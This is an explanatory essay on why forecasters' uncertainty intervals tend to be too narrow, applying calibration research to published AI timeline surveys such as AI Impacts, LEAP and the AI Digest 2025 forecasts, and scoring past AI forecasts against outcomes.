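Small samples probably don't fully explain why stated intervals are too narrow. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions. The intervals contained the correct answer 43% of the time, and the median participant would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%. In the normal example, a person with four draws would need to widen a 95% interval by a factor of only about 2.1.

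### Intervals that are worth hearing

Yaniv and Foster see narrow intervals as a compromise between being right and being informative. In an earlier experiment, they told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and showed them two estimates of that number, 140–150 and 50–300. Although only the wide interval contained the correct answer, 90% of respondents preferred the narrow one.

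If listeners prefer precision, speakers have a reason to supply it. Yaniv and Foster tested this by asking another group to answer the same 42 questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. They could choose how precise to be, for example by naming a year, a decade or a century. Their intervals were not significantly narrower than those of the people who had to be 95% sure. So when a researcher asks for a 95% interval, people may just give the kind of range they would give a friend.

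The temptation to give a precise forecast is stronger because listeners can appreciate its precision immediately but can't check its accuracy until later. For a forecast of HLMI, that may be after the forecaster has retired.

Some philosophers have used this trade-off to argue that psychologists overstate the case for irrational overconfidence. They point to three findings that are hard to explain if people's beliefs are simply too narrow. In one study, the widths of people's 99% and 75% intervals did not differ significantly. In another, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated, on average, that six were correct. In a third, people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a single range, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper bounds separately.

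According to the philosophers, the form of the question matters because it determines what makes an answer informative. A person asked for a range can give a more informative answer by narrowing it. If she is instead asked how sure she is that Britain has at least 60 million people, exaggerating doesn't make her answer more informative in this way, because "95%" rules out no more of the possible answers than "50%" does.

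Critics reply that the value of being informative in everyday talk does not excuse narrow intervals when a researcher has asked for 90% ones. They say a participant who understands the request and has a reason to be calibrated should widen her answer. Defenders answer that most experiments provide no such reason. Paying people for a hit rate close to 90% would not work either, because hit rates are easy to game. Defenders also suggest that people may find it hard to drop a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

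A better incentive would charge forecasters the width of each 90% interval plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the truth. A forecaster minimises her expected charge by choosing an interval that she believes the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of falling above. If people paid in this way gave much wider intervals, the philosophers' account would gain considerable support. Its defenders concede that otherwise people would be making a real mistake, at least in that setting.

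90% intervals that contain the truth half the time mislead people planning around an AI forecast, whatever the forecaster's motive. The motive matters when choosing a remedy, because a forecaster who is more uncertain than her stated interval implies only needs to be asked a better question.

*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, by Hu and Simmons, describes a rival explanation for the benefit of separate bounds. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, who studied such bounds in 2004, suggest that considering each one separately makes people sample their knowledge twice and retrieve a wider range of evidence. Either way, 57% is still far short of 80%. AI surveys that ask for the 10% and 90% years separately may get some of this benefit, but the resulting intervals will probably still be too narrow.

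### Faith in a first estimate

A third cause is that people put too much weight on their initial idea of a quantity. Suppose someone has to guess the commute of a worker chosen at random in Philadelphia. She should allow for variation between commutes and for the possibility that she is wrong about the typical commute. Soll and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

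In one study, 594 online participants spread probability over ranges of commuting time, household income, home prices, education and temperature for randomly chosen American cities. Researchers scored how concentrated each distribution was, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty about one range. The average score was 0.44, slightly above the 0.40 of the real distributions. But participants favoured the wrong ranges so often that their accuracy justified a score of only 0.24. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

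So people judged the variation in the world about right but did not widen their distributions to account for their own ignorance. Some of them also received the true median for each question. This made them more accurate, but their distributions were about as concentrated as everyone else's. Those who had to guess the median were overconfident by about 11 points, compared with about 8 for those who received it, because they had not widened their distributions to allow for the extra uncertainty.

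Making a second estimate may not help much either. In the *Fermian guesstimation* experiment, participants estimated each quantity twice, and in some conditions they were prompted before the second estimate, for example to consider why the first might be wrong. Their 90% intervals contained the true value 30–34% of the time on the first estimate and only 31–35% on the second.

The same omission could make the interval in a timeline forecast much too narrow. Suppose a researcher has a model of AI progress in which HLMI arrives in 2045 with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the error in the model's central date has a standard deviation of 12 years, the right standard deviation for the forecast is $\sqrt{5^2+12^2}=13$ years. An interval based on the model alone would be less than half as wide as it should be, even if the researcher made no mistakes within the model.

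### When experience narrows a belief

The experiments in *Wide of the Mark* give reason to doubt that watching outcomes always makes people better calibrated. Moore, Carter and Yang found that people spread their probabilities for chance events too widely, for example when predicting which bin a ball would land in after dropping through rows of pegs. People who start with such wide distributions may learn from the outcomes to narrow them.

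Yet the same people's confidence intervals were too narrow to be well calibrated. Soll and colleagues explain that a person's distribution has to cover both the spread of the balls and her own errors about where they tend to fall, so it can be wider than the true distribution and still be too narrow.

Experience could then make calibration worse. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, and a novice's central estimate is typically off by 8. To be well calibrated, she needs to state a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+8^2}=12.8$. If she states 12, her 90% intervals will contain the outcome 88% of the time. Experience then teaches her that the true standard deviation of outcomes is 10, so she states 10 instead. If her central estimates also become accurate, her hit rate rises to 90%, but if they stay as far off as before, she becomes more overprecise and her hit rate falls to 80%.

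Both kinds of learning tend to happen together when a person watches hundreds of balls fall through the same machine. But someone who follows AI may learn how much benchmark scores vary from year to year while learning little about when HLMI will arrive. She would then have good reason to narrow her forecasts of benchmark scores, but not her forecast of HLMI.

People's intervals are sometimes too wide to be well calibrated. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020), participants gave 50% intervals for the next ball from a bingo cage with balls numbered 1 to 100. The intervals contained the result 66% of the time. Since every number was equally likely, the intervals must have been about 66 numbers wide on average, when 50 would have been enough. The same people's 50% intervals for the weights of strangers in photographs contained the true weight 69% of the time.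 This is the opposite of what Alpert and Raiffa found, and it suggests that overprecision depends on the task and the confidence level, so advice to widen every interval will sometimes be wrong.

### What feedback teaches

Giving forecasters feedback on their own hits and misses has had modest results, though it ought to help more than seeing outcomes alone because it shows them whether their confidence was justified. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes two training studies, one with 22 hour-long test sessions and the other with six two-hour sessions. In both, training reduced overconfidence, but the benefit faded over time and carried over only in part to other tasks.

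Intervals may stay too narrow partly because people who give narrow ones do not find their misses surprising. Moore and Schatz had 446 people guess the weights of five strangers and say how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. Average confidence was 66%, but only 36% of the guesses were that close. When participants learned the true weight after each guess, those who had been more confident were more surprised to be wrong. In another study, which used 50% intervals, people with narrow intervals were hardly more surprised by a miss than people with wide ones. Feedback about intervals may therefore do little to show people that they need to correct anything.

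Life experience does not seem to reduce overconfidence. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that older people were more confident that they knew the truth when they stated probabilities. When people gave intervals, their confidence did not rise or fall with age.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the IARPA tournament, in which forecasters gave probabilities for world events that were usually less than a year away. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three seasons, leaving out the superforecasters. On average, forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and that outcome occurred 63.3% of the time. They did worst on events they called 100% certain, which happened only 84% of the time.

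The tournament's organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The training included a warning about overconfidence and a practice test with feedback.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
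| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the effect lasted the whole season. The reduction was about as large in teams, but there it could be due to chance. All of these groups received regular scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that feedback.

Forecasters in their third season were about as well calibrated as those in their first, who were already well calibrated. This suggests that experience was not the main reason for their good calibration. It is less clear whether calibration improved within a season, because the paper reports an improvement in one place and finds no evidence of one in another. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question also had little to do with their calibration.

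Confidence and accuracy did rise together as a question approached its deadline. Forecasters recognised that they knew more and raised their confidence by about the right amount. This supports sequential learning in a limited sense, since people who are scored often against clear outcomes can keep their confidence in line with incoming evidence, but it doesn't show that years of practice produce this ability.

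Forecasters of AI timelines work under less favourable conditions. Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts may be the closer comparison, because his experts also had little timely feedback. Moore and colleagues cite that study as finding experts overconfident by an average of 12 points, and by more than 20 points among those who made long-term forecasts in their own field. All of these figures describe probabilities of events, so they are only indirect evidence about the width of date intervals.

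### Better ways of asking

Telling people to be less confident has little effect. Alpert and Raiffa pleaded with their students, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and Yaniv and Foster note that people do not seem to widen their intervals enough even after such warnings. Later researchers have tried changing the question instead.

*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) proposed a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). The researcher divides the whole range of possible answers into bins, and the participant gives the probability that the truth lies in each. For HLMI, the bins might be the 2030s, the 2040s and so on, with one for later dates and one for "never". The researcher then calculates a 90% interval from these probabilities. In three experiments, these intervals were much less overprecise than the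 intervals people stated directly. Haran and colleagues attribute the improvement to the bins forcing people to consider every possible outcome.

Hu and Simmons suspected that the bins might widen intervals without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose a participant is sure that the answer lies in one of two bins out of eight. Leaving the other six empty may look like a mistake to her, so she puts 2% in each. That places 12% outside her two bins, so her 90% interval has to extend beyond them, even though she is as confident as before.

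To remove this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one of their ten preregistered studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in a distribution with eight bins, some gave a 90% interval and some did neither. Afterwards, they all said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the truth, and chose between a sure 20 cents and 40 cents only if it was. Participants made their predictions before these tasks, so filling in the bins could change their confidence but not their accuracy.

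Across Hu and Simmons's ten studies, filling in the bins usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons had expected to confirm that the bins reduce overconfidence. The result was the same whether people made their best guess before or after the distribution, and several attempts to lower confidence failed or backfired. They conclude that dividing up the probabilities seems to reinforce what people already believe.

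SPIES may still be useful to someone who pools forecasts, because pooling needs distributions that match the outcomes, and Hu and Simmons tested people's confidence in their best guess. If bins lead people to put a little more probability on outcomes they would otherwise have ignored, the resulting intervals may contain the truth more often, even if the forecasters don't believe in the extra width. But bins don't eliminate overconfidence in the distributions. Participants in the study by Soll and colleagues used them and were still overconfident by 10 points. A forecaster who becomes more attached to her best guess by filling in the bins may also be slower to revise it.

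Another option is to widen a forecaster's intervals after she gives them, but it is hard to know by how much. In Yaniv and Foster's study of 95% intervals, every participant's intervals had to be widened by a factor of at least 5 to be well calibrated, and for the middle half of participants the factor ranged from 11 to 25. Alpert and Raiffa also found large differences between individuals and between questions. A forecaster who has read about overprecision may already have widened her intervals. An analyst would therefore have to estimate the factor from each forecaster's own record on questions similar to the one at hand.

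## What the published survey distributions contain

An analyst needs a forecaster's intervals to score or widen them, but reports of AI surveys usually give readers much less, often a single year such as 2047. That year summarises thousands of answers, and analysts make several choices in summarising them that can change the date, the spread or both.

### From three answers to a curve

The best-documented example is the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. In the 2023 round, each respondent asked the HLMI question gave three numbers, either years for fixed probabilities or probabilities for fixed numbers of years. Adamczewski reports how widely these raw answers varied.

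| Answer about HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the resulting curves, which respondents never saw. A gamma distribution starts at zero in the present and has a long tail of late dates.

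A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. For many people the error is small. If someone gave the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, a gamma curve that matches the 50% answer exactly can put the 10% point at 4.9 years and the 90% point at 53. But Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two answers and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a probability of 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

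When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three answers, the pooled curve hardly changed. But the gamma fitting distorts the ends of individual researchers' intervals, so anyone checking whether those researchers are calibrated should score their raw answers.

A gamma curve also rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive. When asked for a 90% year, such a respondent can do little except enter a huge number. Some may have done this, since the mean answer was about 457,000 years away, while the median was 50 years.

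### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of the two forms of the question for the whole survey, so the two groups should have held much the same views. But the pooled curve crosses 50% after 17 years for respondents who gave years and after 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

The raw answers show the same gap. The median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance on HLMI arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put 30% on the same period. The gamma curve fitted above implies about an 80% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but the median answer to the direct question about 40 years was 50%.

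The effect also appears in questions about things other than HLMI. When the survey asked when the job of retail salesperson could be automated, 85% of those who gave years put a 50% chance at 2043 or earlier. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance by 2043 was only 50%. Grace and colleagues report that asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

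The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, lies between the quite different answers that two groups gave. Part of the pooled curve's width comes from the wording of the question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree.

The framing effect also means that the two groups can't both be calibrated across many milestones. If milestones tend to arrive when one group expects, the other group's forecasts will be mostly too early or mostly too late. The sampling account of overprecision gives some reason to expect narrower intervals from people who state years. But the groups also centre their forecasts on different dates, so their hit rates will depend on the pace of AI progress as well as on the widths of their intervals.

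### Every task and every occupation

The 69-year gap between HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116 is harder to explain, because both questions asked only about feasibility and told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't specific to one sample.

Grace and colleagues also note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The 2047 date depends on that assumption, so a reader who thinks a war or an economic collapse might interrupt research has reason to expect HLMI somewhat later.

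This instruction probably can't explain the whole gap. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve reached only 20% in 2051. If the two milestones are the same event and disruption explains the whole gap, respondents must have thought there was at least a 60% chance that a disruption would hold AI back until after 2051, which few of them are likely to have believed.

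The other difference is that the FAOL group first answered questions about particular occupations. They gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and dated that too. Having just considered a hard case, they may have given a later date for full automation, while people asked about "every task" may have pictured more ordinary tasks. This is only a guess, but a future survey could test it by leaving out these earlier questions for half of the FAOL group.

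The 2023 survey also allows a third estimate, based on past progress. Researchers said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered 40% in ten years, it would need another 15 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because each projection covered a single area of AI and did not account for acceleration.

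Readers are more likely to come across the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

### An even chance by 2047, or one in five by 2048

Adamczewski thinks a survey will end up with one headline result whatever its authors intend, so he treats the two questions as two wordings of the same question. He gives them equal weight and takes the median probability at each date. The table compares his result with his rerun of the original method, which puts the midpoint for FAOL at 2110 instead of the published 2116.

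| Question and pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Two writers can therefore accurately report different forecasts from the same survey, depending on which analysis they use. One can report a 50% chance of full automation by 2047, and the other a 20% chance by 2048.

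The average probability of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, the strangest date in the table. Most respondents' curves show FAOL as nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority still give it a low probability, which keeps the average down for centuries. The median doesn't depend on how low the minority's probabilities are.

That is also why median pooling produces a more concentrated curve. Suppose 101 researchers are each certain of a different year from 2030 to 2130. Since 31 of them expect the milestone by 2060, the mean probability that it arrives by then is 31%, while the median is zero. The median stays at zero until 2080, when it jumps to 100%. The mean curve has an 80% interval of roughly 2040 to 2120, but the median curve puts all the probability on 2080.

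Real respondents are less extreme, but their answers follow the same pattern. Among those who gave probabilities for FAOL, the mean chance of it within 20 years was 12% and the median was 2%, but by 2200 the median was higher than the mean. Adamczewski found that for every milestone he plotted, the median curve gave a more confident forecast than the mean curve, starting below it and later rising above it.

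The experiments on interval estimates suggest that researchers' individual curves are probably too narrow. If so, median pooling discards some of the disagreement between researchers that would have compensated for that narrowness. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low".

He is much more confident that a summary should show how far respondents disagree. His pooled curve is at 20% in 2048, when a quarter of the individual curves are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%. In 2103 the middle half range from 25% to 100%. Some of this range comes from mixing two questions and two ways of asking them, but a reader who saw only the pooled 20% would not know about it.

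For a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates instead of the median year. His version is that full automation is unlikely to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be by 2103. This shows that the forecast spans a range of dates, but not how much of that range comes from disagreement.

### The band around the average

Graphs of the survey results show a shaded band around the average curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band does not show the range of expert opinion or a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time, though a casual reader could easily mistake it for either.

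The band comes from a procedure called the *bootstrap*. A computer draws many samples from the actual respondents, each the same size as the original group, and can pick the same person more than once. It averages the curves in each sample, and the band covers the middle 95% of those averages at each date. This shows how much the average might have changed if a different set of similar researchers had replied.

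The average answer varies little from one large sample to another. Suppose people's probabilities for some date have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is in line with the raw answers about HLMI within 20 years. With 1,714 respondents, the average has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{1714}\approx0.7$ points, so its 95% confidence band extends about 1.4 points either side. Four times as many respondents would halve the width of the band, even if they disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 band on their graph is narrower than the 2022 band only because more people replied. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

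The raw answers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation is doubt within each person and how much is disagreement between people. Because late dates stretch the scale, the calculation uses the logarithm of the number of years and treats it as normally distributed. A typical respondent's 10% and 90% answers were 5 and 50 years. The respondents' 50% answers ran from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 at the 85th. The corresponding standard deviations are

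$$\sigma_{\text{within}}\approx\frac{\ln(50/5)}{2.56}=0.90,\qquad \sigma_{\text{between}}\approx\frac{\ln(50/7)}{2.07}=0.95$$

where 2.56 and 2.07 are the numbers of standard deviations between those percentiles of a normal curve. Squaring the two figures gives 0.81 and 0.90, so doubt within individuals accounts for about 47% of the variation and disagreement between them for about 53%. The estimate is crude because it treats the median answers as if one person had given them, and it covers only the respondents who gave years. Still, it suggests that a reader who sees one expert's interval is missing about half of the uncertainty in the field, even if that expert's interval is a typical one.

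### Who answered

The bootstrap band also does not account for the people who ignored the invitation. In 2023, about 15% of those invited took part. In *FAQ*, her reply to common criticisms of the survey, Grace argues that this response rate is normal for a survey of its size and that few people dropped out after starting. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about AI risk.

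Response rates still varied between groups. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a sample without this imbalance would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

AI Impacts collected answers for the newest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The forecast now reaches a 50% chance of HLMI in 2042 and of FAOL in 2098, so answers to the two similar questions are still 56 years apart.

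Portfolio also reports a warning that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. The organisers find participants through papers at six academic venues, where those companies have been publishing less. The direction of any resulting bias depends on whether company researchers expect earlier dates than academics do. The article gives only the 50% years for the two milestones, so readers can see that the midpoint has moved but not whether the researchers have become more or less certain.

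### A date with a condition attached

AI Impacts takes a new sample of researchers for each round. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly, so readers can see how individuals change their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and it also surveys superforecasters.

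Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

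The Institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the experts' median date, but that median applies only within the 80% of cases in which a majority of the panel agrees before 2100. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 50% of 80%, or 40%, not the 50% a reader could easily infer from the heading. Probabilities for other dates must also be multiplied by 80% to give overall probabilities.

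| By | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$. That is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The overall probability doesn't reach 90% by 2100, so an 80% interval would have a start date but no end date before then. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year.

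These products are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%. Given that it happens, their chances for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 80%, but not necessarily in the same order. The product of the medians, 80% and 50%, is 40%. But if the panellist who said 60% also said 50%, her overall chance is 30%, which is also the median of the three overall chances. Other pairings give medians of 40% or 47.5%. The Institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

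The event is also the majority opinion of a panel, which may come years after the technology itself, or before it if the panel is too lenient. The Institute's question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Under this definition, the system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same results describes a different milestone, a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Outperforming a 90th-percentile professional is easier than beating the best one, and the footnote includes no cost limit.

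The two expert groups' headline years, 2047 for HLMI and 2050 for LEAP, are much closer together than the forecasts behind them. HLMI is in most respects the harder milestone, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet LEAP's experts put their easier milestone at about 2057 once the condition is removed. Part of the difference may come from the pooling rule, since the HLMI date comes from averaged probabilities and the LEAP figures are medians. LEAP's milestone also requires a commercial product and the agreement of a majority, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

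## How AI forecasts with known outcomes have scored

Some AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes, mostly those made a few months to a few years ahead. Their scores usually measure accuracy, which doesn't separate errors in the median from intervals that were too narrow or too wide. The most direct evidence on interval width comes from a survey that asked for forecasts about the end of 2025 and let respondents add 80% intervals.

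### Intervals for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, whom the organisers found through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later helped compare the answers with the outcomes. The respondents were not typical experts. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

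Five of the questions were about *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for testing AI. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems. Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

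| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals given | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |

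In total, 702 of the 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the outcome. The hit rate was 81% on the benchmarks and 65% on the other two questions. The overall rate is much better than in laboratory studies, where 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time.

The figure is uncertain because the 906 intervals were scored against only seven outcomes. If everyone had given the same perfectly calibrated 80% interval on each question, each question's hit rate would have been 100% or 0%, and the average would have approached 80% only over many questions. If the seven hit rates are treated as independent, their average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 67% to 87%. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the true range is probably wider. The respondents were probably less overprecise than people in laboratory studies,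 but they may have been moderately overprecise.

The forecasters also had some advantages. Giving an interval was optional, and only 35–39% of those who answered each question gave a valid one, so those who did may have thought hardest about their uncertainty. The organisers also told forecasters the best score so far on each benchmark and, for most benchmarks, how well humans did, which is more help than most laboratory participants get.

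Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and does not say whether it recalculated the hit rate. The correction could change the OSWorld hit rate, because respondents had read that computer science students complete 72.4% of the tasks, and an interval that ended there would contain the old outcome but miss the new one. Even if the OSWorld hit rate were 60%, the overall hit rate would still be at least 74%.

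### Wrong centres and narrow widths

Revenue forecasts had the lowest hit rate. The median forecast was about half the outcome, so most of the misses were probably too low. Part of this error came from the survey itself, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so an up-to-date figure might have closed about half of the gap in proportional terms. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8 times in a year.

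The Cybench question, which had the second-lowest hit rate, had a similar problem. The organisers gave 35% as the best score so far because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%. Outdated starting points probably lowered the medians on both questions, and many people's intervals were too narrow to allow for this.

The median forecast of public concern was about three times the outcome, but 73% of the forecast intervals were wide enough to include it.

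RE-Bench shows more clearly whether forecasters' intervals were wide enough, because the median forecast was almost exactly right. When the group's median is right, a forecaster's interval misses only if her own median was off and her interval was too narrow to cover the error. On such a question, well over 80% of a calibrated group's 80% intervals should therefore contain the outcome, to make up for questions on which most forecasters are wrong together. If shared and individual errors are equally large and normally distributed, the share should be about 93%. It was 87%, which suggests the intervals were slightly too narrow. However, the equal split is an assumption, and this is only one question.

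FrontierMath looks like a second such case, with a median forecast of 40% and an outcome of 40.7%, but its hit rate was only 77%. The median was accurate partly by coincidence, because people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30 points too low and later respondents were about 10 points too high. Many of the misses may therefore come from forecasts centred on the wrong value.

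The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for a higher rating on cybersecurity and 65% for one on models' autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median was 30%. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave this question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. With that ruling, the three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The cybersecurity and autonomy medians alone score 0.14.

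Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups' forecasts did about equally well. On the benchmark questions, the early group's forecasts averaged −0.014 and the late group's +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, with higher being better. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p=0.39$), so a year of results gave almost no reason to prefer one group's date for HLMI to the other's. The two groups may also disagree more about how much benchmark scores matter than about what next year's scores will be.

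The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 respondents. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. If one of the most accurate respondents made the same error on revenue as the median one, pooling their answers could not have removed it.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

Analysts can sometimes detect overprecision before any outcome is known. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini described asking readers of his website for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, many of them with 90% intervals. One question asked what share of the other participants in a programming contest the best AI system would have beaten. Whatever the answer is, at most half of the readers' 90% intervals can contain it.

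A group's intervals limit its hit rate, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. If five people give 90% intervals of 20–40, 30–50, 45–70, 60–80 and 85–95, no number lies in more than two of them, so the group's hit rate can't exceed 40%. If this ceiling averages 50% across questions, the group's 90% intervals will contain the truth at most half the time on average. The real hit rate may be lower, because some outcomes may fall where fewer intervals overlap.

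Carlini says that his readers were overconfident on every question. His method shows that many of their intervals must miss, but not which ones, or whether they miss because they are centred in the wrong place or because they are too narrow. Any reader could, however, have avoided a miss on the contest question by answering 0–100%. The result is also little evidence of how well calibrated the pool is, since a linear pool of narrow intervals scattered across the whole scale may be wide enough to be calibrated.

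Carlini's readers seem to have done much worse than the AI Digest respondents, and it is unclear why. Both groups were volunteers with an interest in AI, but Carlini's readers were forecasting two to five years ahead instead of one, and the AI Digest respondents had recent scores to start from. If the longer range explains the gap, intervals for HLMI may be even worse, but the groups differ in too many ways to establish that it does.

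### Faster than forecast

Scores for forecasts up to about three years ahead come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are language models' scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

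| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

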